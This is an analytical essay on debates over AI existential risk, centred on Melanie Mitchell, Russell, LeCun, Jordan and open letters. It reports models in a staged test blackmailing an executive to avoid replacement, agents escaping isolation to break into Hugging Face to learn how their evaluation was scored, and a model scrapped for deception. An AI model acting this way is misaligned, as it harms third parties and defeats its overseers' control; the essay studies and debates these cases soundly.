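In his warning, Russell assumes that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue a goal no sensible person would want. Melanie Mitchell doubts that a machine could be that intelligent and lack good sense. She has argued against the idea since at least November 2019, when she published *We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* in the *New York Times*, according to her list of *Essays and Book Reviews*. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is blunter and calls superintelligence a science-fiction term.

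### Four fallacies about intelligence

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) starts with the field's record of bad predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. When such hopes failed, funding collapsed, recovered and collapsed again. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She blames the repeated overconfidence partly on four fallacies.

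The first is to assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. One of her examples is a description of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". That example is much less convincing now, because today's chatbots and agents grew out of GPT-3 and can do many more kinds of work.

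The second fallacy is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. Computers mastered chess and Go while they still couldn't walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, whereas deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer. People therefore underestimate the abilities they use without thinking.

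The third concerns what the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976 called "wishful mnemonics", names that credit a program with the mental ability its author hopes it has. He advised anyone who had called a routine UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell extends this criticism to the names of tests. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" data set may have learned its statistical quirks and still read badly elsewhere.

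The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Many cognitive scientists think that human thought depends on having a body, and that emotions and social life help make it possible. Mitchell has since become more cautious. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though a body makes learning more efficient.

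The four fallacies are good reasons to distrust forecasts, but they don't favour late dates over early ones. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how close human-level AI is, nobody can be confident that it is far away.

### Whether intelligence brings good sense

Mitchell's objection to Bostrom and Russell follows from the fourth fallacy. Bostrom holds that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and imagines a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Russell imagines a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. Mitchell replies that both machines have superhuman ingenuity but no basic common sense. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and a practical understanding of the world, and that it isn't clear these can be separated. *Examining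 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes her telling El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

Mitchell is right that a machine too foolish to see that people want to stay alive would hardly count as superintelligent. But Russell's harvest machine could understand the town's need for water and still ignore it. To answer him, Mitchell needs the stronger claim that a machine that understands what people value will come to value it too. Her evidence comes from human beings, and even they can understand what others value without coming to value it themselves, as good con artists do with their victims.

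Her later writing makes the claim harder to defend. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she writes that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires of its own, and that it lacks people's "profound caring about the consequences of our actions". The same essay mentions that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system that does outstanding mathematics and cares about nothing looks like an example of the separation she doubted in 2021. She could answer that such a system isn't really intelligent, but the danger depends on what it can do, whether or not people call that intelligence.

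Mitchell also complains that these stories give the machine the "programmability of a computer", as if someone could simply type in a goal. Many people who worry about AI, including Russell, agree that nobody can do this and consider that inability part of the danger.

### Why a high score can mislead

A person who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions, but nobody can make this kind of inference about an AI system, which may do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. People call this jagged intelligence, and Mitchell thinks the usual tests don't reveal it.

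In December 2025 Mitchell gave a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and wrote it up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She told the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Official investigators declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

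Pfungst found this out by testing other explanations for the right answers, which Mitchell says AI researchers seldom do. Her Yale Review essay gives several cases where it mattered:

- GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the earlier ones.
- A program that classified skin lesions was more likely to call one malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often put rulers beside malignant lesions.
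- Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count.

### Puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

Some of Mitchell's experiments use the letter puzzles that her program Copycat solved. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the alphabet to test whether GPT-3 would still do well.

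In one version, the letters *b* and *u* trade places, so *t* is followed by *b*. The string *q r s t* should then become *q r s b*, but someone following the normal alphabet would answer *q r s u*. Other versions reordered up to 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell gave 263 people 14 puzzles each and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of puzzle. On simple puzzles, people did well with any alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when it changed. On complicated puzzles, both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet.

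*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation, that GPT-4 is bad at counting. When it could count by running code, it solved scrambled-alphabet puzzles about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a strange alphabet, but a whole puzzle requires keeping track of several positions at once. The reply weakens the conclusion that GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy, but not the finding that a change that hardly affects people's performance can make a model fail.

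### What the models saw in coloured grids

In a later paper from Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared the answers the models gave with their reasons. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, 30 on each of 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside or above and below. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to but easier than those in ARC, a well-known test on which an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88%.

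Three models from 2025 got one attempt at each puzzle and had to give both the finished grid and the rule behind it in words. They saw the grids either as pictures or as tables of digits standing for colours, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which online volunteers worked from pictures. The table shows how often each solver got the grid exactly right, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

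| Solver | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

Judged on its grids alone, o3 did slightly better than people when it was given the puzzles as numbers. Beger and her colleagues then read the rules and sorted them by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or were wrong.

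In one puzzle, the solver should pick out the colour in the middle of a row, with colours represented by numbers. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to produce the right grid. If the row is 3, 5, 8, the middle number is also the second smallest, so both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 3, 8, the middle number is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

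When the models got a grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, according to Mitchell's account of her talk. People did so about 90% of the time. If the 70% holds for o3, it gave the right grid for the intended reason in about 54% of puzzles (0.7 × 77.1), compared with about 66% for people (0.9 × 73.0). On that measure o3 would be about twelve points behind people, although it was about four points ahead on correct grids alone.

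With pictures, by contrast, scores of around 5% understated the models' ability to abstract. The models often stated the intended rule but then failed to produce the grid, for instance because they misjudged its size.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that people saw colours while the models received digits. Only the models could have relied on patterns in the digits, and people might have relied on some of them too if they had seen them. As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that fits every example also isn't a logical mistake. Such a rule still matters because people who assume the machine has grasped the same idea as they have will be surprised by what it does next.

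### Role-play and the word "scheming"

Mitchell is also suspicious of reports that AI systems lie and plot. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (2025), a column for *Science*, she describes a test in which Anthropic's staff told models to play "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's email and whose goal is to improve American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace Alex with a system that had a different goal, and that the chief executive was having an affair. Mitchell reports that in nearly all the tests, the models threatened the executive to prevent the replacement.

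Mitchell finds it implausible that the models wanted to survive, and suggests two simpler causes. The first is role-play. Language models learn to continue text in character, and science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to save themselves. The test supplied the role, the threat and the means of blackmail. Anthropic conceded in its own report that a model may tend to use whatever information it receives, like the gun that has to go off in a Chekhov play. The second cause is training on human feedback, which, as Russell also complains, teaches models to please. For example, one chatbot claimed to have read essays it had never opened.

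*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming in a similar way. It compares this research with attempts to teach language to apes, which began in the 1960s. The chimpanzee Washoe learned to use 132 signs within a few years, and the project at first seemed a great success. The paper argues that claims about AI scheming also rest on weak methods.

Mitchell's explanation of the Alex test is a good one, but it doesn't make the behaviour safe. An agent that is only playing a role would still send a real threat if it had access to real email. Mitchell seems to accept this, because she warns in the same column that agents may expose more misbehaviour and that nobody has an effective way to prevent it.

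Mitchell's *Magical Thinking on AI* (September 2025) criticized the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she wrote that his examples, such as chatbots with hidden agendas and an AI that taught itself new languages, had ordinary explanations in the training data. She worries about such stories partly because politicians believe them. She told Riley that well-known people were calling AI systems sentient and devious, and that these claims were influencing policy.

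### What Mitchell fears, and how she differs from LeCun

Many of Mitchell's fears go back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1960s wrote Eliza, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with a few templates. Some users thought it understood them deeply. Weizenbaum worried that people would trust such programs too much, give up control to them and let the programs think for them. Mitchell told Riley that all of this is still a danger, along with the use of AI in warfare.

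She also points to harm that AI is already doing. In a 2025 book review for the TLS, she lists racial and gender bias, misinformation, scams and failures in legal and medical work. She adds in her *Science* column that invented citations have appeared in court rulings and a White House report. In the review, she describes the dangers of superintelligence as more speculative and "science fiction-like".

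Mitchell thinks the words people use for AI affect how they respond to it. Some scholars regard language models as "cultural technologies", closer to a library or the printing press than to a mind. A library can't be anyone's therapist, and it needs different rules from an agent that might go rogue. The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions, but it suits an agent much less well because an agent, unlike a library, can take hundreds of steps on its own.

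Mitchell told Riley that, like LeCun, she thinks human intelligence isn't very general and that machines need models of the world, which she doubts language models have. But LeCun expects engineers to build machines that outdo people, with objectives and guardrails that keep them under control. He has stayed calm, even after the Hugging Face attack, because he is confident in engineering. Mitchell shows little of that confidence in her *Science* column, where she points out that even the engineers who design and train these models barely understand how they work.

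They differ in what they would allow. Melanie Mitchell counts herself among the researchers who think the risks are already too serious to ignore, and she cites *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which argues that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. Its lead author, Margaret Mitchell, is a different person. She and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into seventeen months after the paper appeared. Melanie Mitchell rejects the extinction story but would forbid fully autonomous agents, which feature in most versions of it.

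### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Mitchell told El País that putting all the focus on existential threats takes attention away from what matters now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out a general version of this argument. In that version, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms because it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, shifts company publicity from the present to the future, and leads to laws aimed at future systems.

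The paper looks for evidence of each effect and finds little. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction. Executives already had plenty of influence, and industries such as tobacco usually play down the risks of their products. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are possible, since cleaning biased data does little to prevent an AI takeover, but judges the argument "largely unsupported".

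Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause on AI in 2023, so he has a stake in the answer. The evidence is also fairly thin. A governor's choice of bills doesn't show what he would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nearly all the evidence dates from before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages and prompted promises of new laws. The case against the distraction argument was convincing for 2024, but someone needs to make it again with newer evidence. Mitchell's own wording is harder to refute, because putting *all* the focus on extinction would be a mistake, though hardly anyone recommends that.

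### Jordan's interview

Jordan is a professor emeritus at Berkeley and now leads a research group at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. He studies AI more as an economic and social system than as an artificial mind. In 2019 he objected to the term "artificial intelligence", which he expected to cause hysteria. Mitchell calls the term AI's "original sin" and notes that two of the field's founders preferred "complex information processing".

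In October 2026 the French newspaper Libération asked Jordan about the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says that superintelligence is a fine subject for science fiction but "very, very harmful" as the dominant topic of debate. He calls the young people who resign from AI companies naive and says they already have their stock options. This doesn't fit Coxon's own account of his unvested shares, and in any case Coxon's motives have no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.

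The part of the interview that deals with an actual argument is about Hinton. Jordan summarizes Hinton's case in four steps and says that none of them is credible:

1. People have worked out how the brain works.
2. They can reproduce it in silicon.
3. They can then copy it as often as they like.
4. The copies can combine what they learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence.

Jordan has a strong case against the first step, since neuroscience is far from a full account of the brain. But Hinton's conclusion doesn't depend on that step. AlphaZero became better at Go than any human without copying a human brain. The third step is true of software, and companies run thousands of copies of a model at once. The first half of the fourth step is also routine, because developers train large models on many chips, each working on different data, and merge the results. The remaining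 doubt is whether this pooling leads to exponential growth, and Jordan would have done better to attack only that claim.

### The July 2026 break-in

Jordan blames the attack on Hugging Face mainly on "bad engineering practices". He thinks OpenAI ran rather stupid experiments, let the agents do anything and encouraged them. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

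METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, investigated the attack in August 2026 and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The attack began during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

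Jordan is clearly right about part of this. The isolation failed, and better engineering might have prevented the episode. But a hacking test encourages agents to hack the target they are given, which doesn't explain why hundreds of them organized an attack on an outside company to find out about their scores. Hinton's worry about subgoals that nobody asked for describes this quite well, and it doesn't require the self-awareness or wish to destroy humans that Jordan ridicules.

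His comparison with chemistry can also be used against him. Engineers set off explosions on purpose, inside strong steel vessels, to measure how violently a dust or gas burns. OpenAI's test environment was meant to provide similar containment. But engineers can calculate how much pressure the steel must withstand, and nobody can yet make an equivalent calculation for a thousand cooperating agents. Russell asks AI companies to meet the standards of aircraft and nuclear power for much the same reason. Jordan dismisses the companies' own calls for regulation as "theater" because he thinks they want to control the rules, but that seems to be a reason for somebody else to write them.

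The break-in also tests Mitchell's explanation of misbehaviour. In July 2025 she could still write that models had blackmailed people or resisted shutdown only in staged tests. A year later, agents did real damage outside a staged test. Role-play doesn't explain this as well as it explains Alex, since few stories are about machines that break into systems to see a marking scheme. Her second cause, training, explains it better if it includes training that rewards high scores. Mitchell would probably object to the word "motive" in METR's findings, but removing it wouldn't change the facts, because the agents' actions were aimed at the scoring system whether or not they wanted anything.

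### Mathematics in 2026

The research institute Epoch AI runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath, whose hardest problems form Tier 4. When Tier 4 was released in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was so easy for the best systems that it could no longer distinguish them. In November, a proof made with AI appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859.

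These results make several sceptical claims out of date. In her talk, Mitchell lists "approximate retrieval" among the reasons for high scores, meaning that a model assembles its answer from similar ones in its training data. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or anything close to it. Being right for the wrong reasons isn't a plausible explanation either, because a proof has to be judged by its reasoning. Mitchell also quoted scholars who warned that success on Olympiad problems doesn't amount to expert mathematical reasoning. They were right about what the Olympiad showed, but AI surpassed expert level within a year.

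Jordan's label of science fiction has also become harder to defend. One proof doesn't amount to superintelligence, but AI has helped to find one that the best human minds could not find in 167 years, in one of the most demanding fields. Anyone who calls the rest science fiction now has to explain why other fields will be different.

The second fallacy Mitchell describes contains the beginnings of such an argument. In 2021 she listed complex mathematics among the things that are hard for people but relatively easy for machines, so she can accept the proof without contradicting herself. Mathematics has exact rules, and a computer can check each step, so a system can practise endlessly with reliable feedback. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case for a similar reason. Most work doesn't allow this kind of practice. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because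 AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The Yale Review essay notes that ten years later, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a shortage of them. Mitchell argues that this is because a job is more than a list of separate tasks.

Programming is a closer test. In January 2026 Amodei said that models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do. In November his company's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the people in charge of a project would accept the AI's changes. This was the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score supports Mitchell's view that skill at well-defined problems doesn't carry over fully to messier work, although by her own standards it means little unless we know how often human programmers would pass. Her warning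 about contaminated tests has also held up. In February OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, until then a leading programming test, had lost its value partly because models had seen some of the problems in training (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

So AI systems' reliability is still uneven in 2026, and the meaning of their scores is still doubtful. Neither fact is very reassuring about existential risk. Carlsmith's first premise requires only a machine that beats people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, not one that does everything well. A system that is brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at judging when to stop would be jagged in Mitchell's sense.

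## Debates and open letters

Russell and Mitchell argued about common sense in machines on a podcast in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. People can only answer yes or no in debates like theirs and in the open letters that followed.

### Russell against Mitchell in 2021

Russell and Mitchell debated each other in *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, a podcast episode from the Canadian series Munk Debates. Russell argued for the motion, which was the episode's title followed by "of our time", and Mitchell argued against it.

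The Computing Community Consortium, an American research group whose council included Mitchell, summarized both cases. Russell argued against fixed objectives, using King Midas and programs that maximize clicks as examples. He wanted a new foundation for the field and said nobody knew how long that would take or how much time was left.

Mitchell answered that superintelligence was too far away to be a short-term existential risk, because seven decades of research had shown AI to be much harder than people expected. She also thought people were far from understanding what intelligence is. She was worried about surveillance, racial and gender bias, and the use of untrustworthy systems.

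Russell and Mitchell disagreed less about timing than it seems. Russell's argument required only that nobody could be sure there was enough time to prepare, so he could be right about starting early even if Mitchell was right that superintelligence was far off. But the motion included the words "of our time", so Mitchell could defeat it just by showing that superintelligence was far off.

Mitchell and Russell disagreed about what intelligence includes. Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones.

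*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's essay, suggests that the two meant different things by "intelligent". On its reading, Russell meant able to steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to understanding people and helping them. The essay draws a comparison with a corporation that is very good at pursuing a short-sighted aim, which people might call powerful but not intelligent. It concludes that the two did not really disagree about whether powerful machines might be dangerous.

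The disagreement seems to be only partly about the word "intelligent". If both speakers had said "powerful" instead, Mitchell's point about what counts as intelligent would have disappeared. Her prediction would have remained, because she also doubts that anyone can build a machine that powerful without giving it common sense. A reader of the essay found the gap in that prediction by pointing out that people often understand what their parents wanted them to want and still keep their own wishes.

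### The vote on June 22, 2023

The second debate took place on stage in Toronto, seven months after ChatGPT's release. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who had helped lead a call that March for a pause in AI development. LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote by email. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, gives the first reported result as 61% to 39%. The organizers later published 64% to 36%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Global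 Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a 4-point gain. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would be 3.8 points, but the same figures rounded to 67% and 64% are 3 points apart.

None of these numbers is good evidence that the audience changed its views. Von Wendt points out that no outsider knows how many people answered the email, and that those who did may have differed from those who didn't. He also counted raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage and got almost a tie, so the real shift could have been larger than the official one.

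The swing also doesn't show changes of opinion that cancelled out. Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the result would have been the same if 20% had moved towards LeCun and Mitchell and 17% had moved the other way. At least one viewer did move the other way, commenting under von Wendt's post that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but that Bengio had changed their mind a little because those points were all familiar.

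Munk Debates picks the winner by how the audience's vote changes during the debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat.

### Where the speakers talked past each other

In *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who also agreed with the motion, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. His list is most useful when read with the interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian news site, before the debate.

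One confusion was whether a danger still counts as a danger if people are going to deal with it. LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making jet engines safe, and that if safe AI turns out to be impossible, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed out that people once planned nuclear-powered cars and dropped the idea. Bengio and Tegmark wanted everyone to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would deal with it. Byrnes compares the disagreement to two views of fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread, but they seldom spread because the fire chief thinks about that danger all day.

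The dispute is partly about words, but LeCun also predicts with confidence that builders will stop in time, and Tegmark rejected that prediction. Tegmark said in his interview that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that commercial pressure had made companies do both. The events of 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra when tests showed that it was deceptive, as LeCun would expect, but by then OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

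The speakers also kept discussing dates and language models, neither of which the motion mentioned. Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He thought Bengio came close to conceding on stage that only AI arriving within 20 years would justify worry. But Bengio had told The Hub that people need to start work whether superhuman AI is three years away or thirty, just as they should have started earlier on climate change.

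Byrnes complains that all four speakers, and Griffiths, slipped from asking whether the risk exists to asking what governments should do, though the first answer doesn't settle the second. Byrnes himself put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%, yet he weakly opposed a ban on large training runs that people were then proposing. Mitchell also changed the subject when she argued that talk of extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that this assumes the motion is false instead of arguing that it is. If the chance of extinction is above 10%, it deserves attention even if other causes then get less.

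In his summary of the debate, von Wendt wrote that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct him, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt, though a sympathetic and careful listener, had mistaken an estimate for the first claim in the argument for existential risk for an estimate of the risk itself. At the other extreme, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

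At the end of each interview, Griffiths asked which of the other side's arguments deserved the most credence. Mitchell chose the danger from malicious people, and LeCun chose the difficulty of designing safe AI. Tegmark and Bengio talked about how people might still reduce the risk instead of naming an argument.

### Two reasons for the same no

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side, but their arguments hardly overlapped. The table compares what they told Griffiths and gives their views on timing as Byrnes understood them.

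| | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match people? | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not through language models | Not in the foreseeable future |
| Why won't it take over? | Engineers will build it to be subservient | AI systems are tools with no desires of their own |
| What about malicious people? | The good side is larger and richer and will have better AI | AI gives them no special new power, and society is resilient |

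Of the four claims that make up "existential risk", LeCun accepts the first, that superintelligence will come, but rejects the second, that it will escape human control. Mitchell rejects the first, at least for any period worth planning for. If LeCun is right that superintelligence will come, Mitchell's main argument fails, and whether the motion is true depends entirely on whether LeCun's safety design works.

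LeCun told Griffiths that nobody had built that design yet, "so we don't know if it works", and a moment later that he had a solution and wasn't worried. Byrnes doubts the solution for technical reasons and expects LeCun's design to produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He adds that LeCun's answer about malicious people also depends on the solution working, because the good side can't use powerful AI for protection if nobody knows how to make it obey.

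LeCun also conceded to The Hub that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would be a danger if they ever reached human-level intelligence. He didn't expect them to, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. In late 2026, language models still run most chatbots and agents, and they do a great deal that LeCun thought would require something else, such as planning long tasks. If he loses the bet, his position will, by his own argument, be much closer to Bengio's.

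Mitchell's evidence has also become dated. She told Griffiths about press reports that GPT-4 had hired a human worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. She had looked into the story and found that a person had suggested hiring someone and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Her correction was fair in 2023, but today's agents can do all of this without a person's help.

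Mitchell's argument from resilience doesn't depend on AI being weak, so it has held up better. She studies complex systems, and said that although such systems are fragile, the many layers of a modern society also protect it against sudden shocks. But one of the three dangers Tegmark described to Griffiths is gradual. Like Russell, Tegmark feared that competition would lead to AI replacing chief executives, then generals and governments, until people were neither in control nor needed. When Griffiths put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she fell back on her view of the technology and said AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future.

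Byrnes thinks Mitchell was too confident about the foreseeable future. He argues that it includes the next thirty years, since governments plan further ahead than that for the climate, and that AI can change a lot in that time, since deep learning was an obscure part of the field thirty years earlier. He also objects to her demand for scientific grounding. If astronomers saw alien ships approaching, he argues, nobody would call the odds of an attack negligible just because they couldn't be calculated from past data. Mitchell could reply that the astronomers can see the ships, whereas she was being asked to worry about a danger nobody had seen. That was a reasonable answer in 2023, though it gets weaker as AI gets more capable.

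### Which side Sutton or Schmidhuber could have taken

Griffiths defined an existential risk for the speakers as either the end of human civilization or a setback from which it can never return to its earlier course. By that definition, Sutton could have spoken for the motion. He expects power to pass from people to AI or augmented humans, and Tegmark's story about companies, armies and countries describes one way this might happen. Tegmark sees this loss of control as the first step towards extinction, while Sutton would call it succession and ask why it has to be bad.

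The word "threat" would therefore have put Sutton on the team opposing the motion, with LeCun and Mitchell, and he would have contradicted them both. LeCun promised that machines would be subservient, but Sutton thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. Mitchell told The Hub, "It's not going to be a post-human world." Sutton predicts roughly that it will be. A listener afraid of AI might have found Sutton's speech against the motion more alarming than Bengio's speech for it.

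Schmidhuber would have fitted better on the side opposing the motion. Like LeCun, he argues that customers don't want dangerous machines, and he expects the most advanced AIs to leave people alone. But he also admitted on a podcast that same month that there is no proof people will be safe forever. The motion didn't define "threat", so two people with identical beliefs could have voted differently. Schmidhuber would have to vote yes if the word meant any danger that nobody can rule out, but he could vote no if it meant a danger large enough to act on, because he considers nuclear weapons far more urgent.

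### Four letters and who signed them

Since 2023, researchers have also had several chances to put their names to a text. Four of the letters make quite different demands:

- The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.
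- The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.
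- A letter of October 13, 2026, which about 400 scientists signed, proposed a global organization that would make rules for containing models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Russell signed the first three letters. None of the four researchers is confirmed to have signed the 2026 letter, whose best-known supporters are Hinton and Bengio.

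The hundreds of signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays for its statement do not include Sutton, Schmidhuber, Mitchell or Jordan. Sutton, Schmidhuber and Mitchell also have no confirmed signatures on the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. Signing would have been out of character for Sutton, who opposes centralized control, and for Schmidhuber, who thinks a moratorium is impossible.

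Signatures are an imperfect guide to what signatories believe. The superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition", but Russell wrote when he signed it that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Other signatories may well have wanted an ordinary ban. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not everyone who signed the pause letter fully agreed with it, and that pranksters or opponents had added some people's names without permission before the official release. The Center for AI Safety was more careful with its own statement two months after the pause letter and confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

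The 2026 letter is the least informative about its signatories' views on extinction, because its demands are the most practical. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that the signatories want companies to deny internet access by default to models that can hack. Nichols (2026) adds in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that they want AI breaches made public. Hinton had extinction in mind, and told the Guardian in an interview published the same day that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". But LeCun and Jordan, who attribute the attack on Hugging Face to poor engineering, could support better containment without believing that AI threatens humanity.

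### What a missing signature can mean

Neither Sutton nor Mitchell signed the extinction statement, but their views differ. Mitchell doubts that the danger is real. Sutton expects AI to take power and sees no need to resist, so he has little reason to make preventing it a global priority. Schmidhuber could object to the statement's placement of AI alongside nuclear war.

Others share the fear but dislike the proposed remedy. Byrnes could consistently have signed the May 2023 extinction statement and refused the pause letter, and readers could not tell why from a list of names. Some people never sign open letters, some have employers who would object, and some are never invited, because organizers often collect the first signatures through their own contacts. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that LeCun was missing when the extinction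 statement came out. Gary Marcus was missing too, but he had been urging governments to regulate AI, so he can't have been absent because he thought it harmless.

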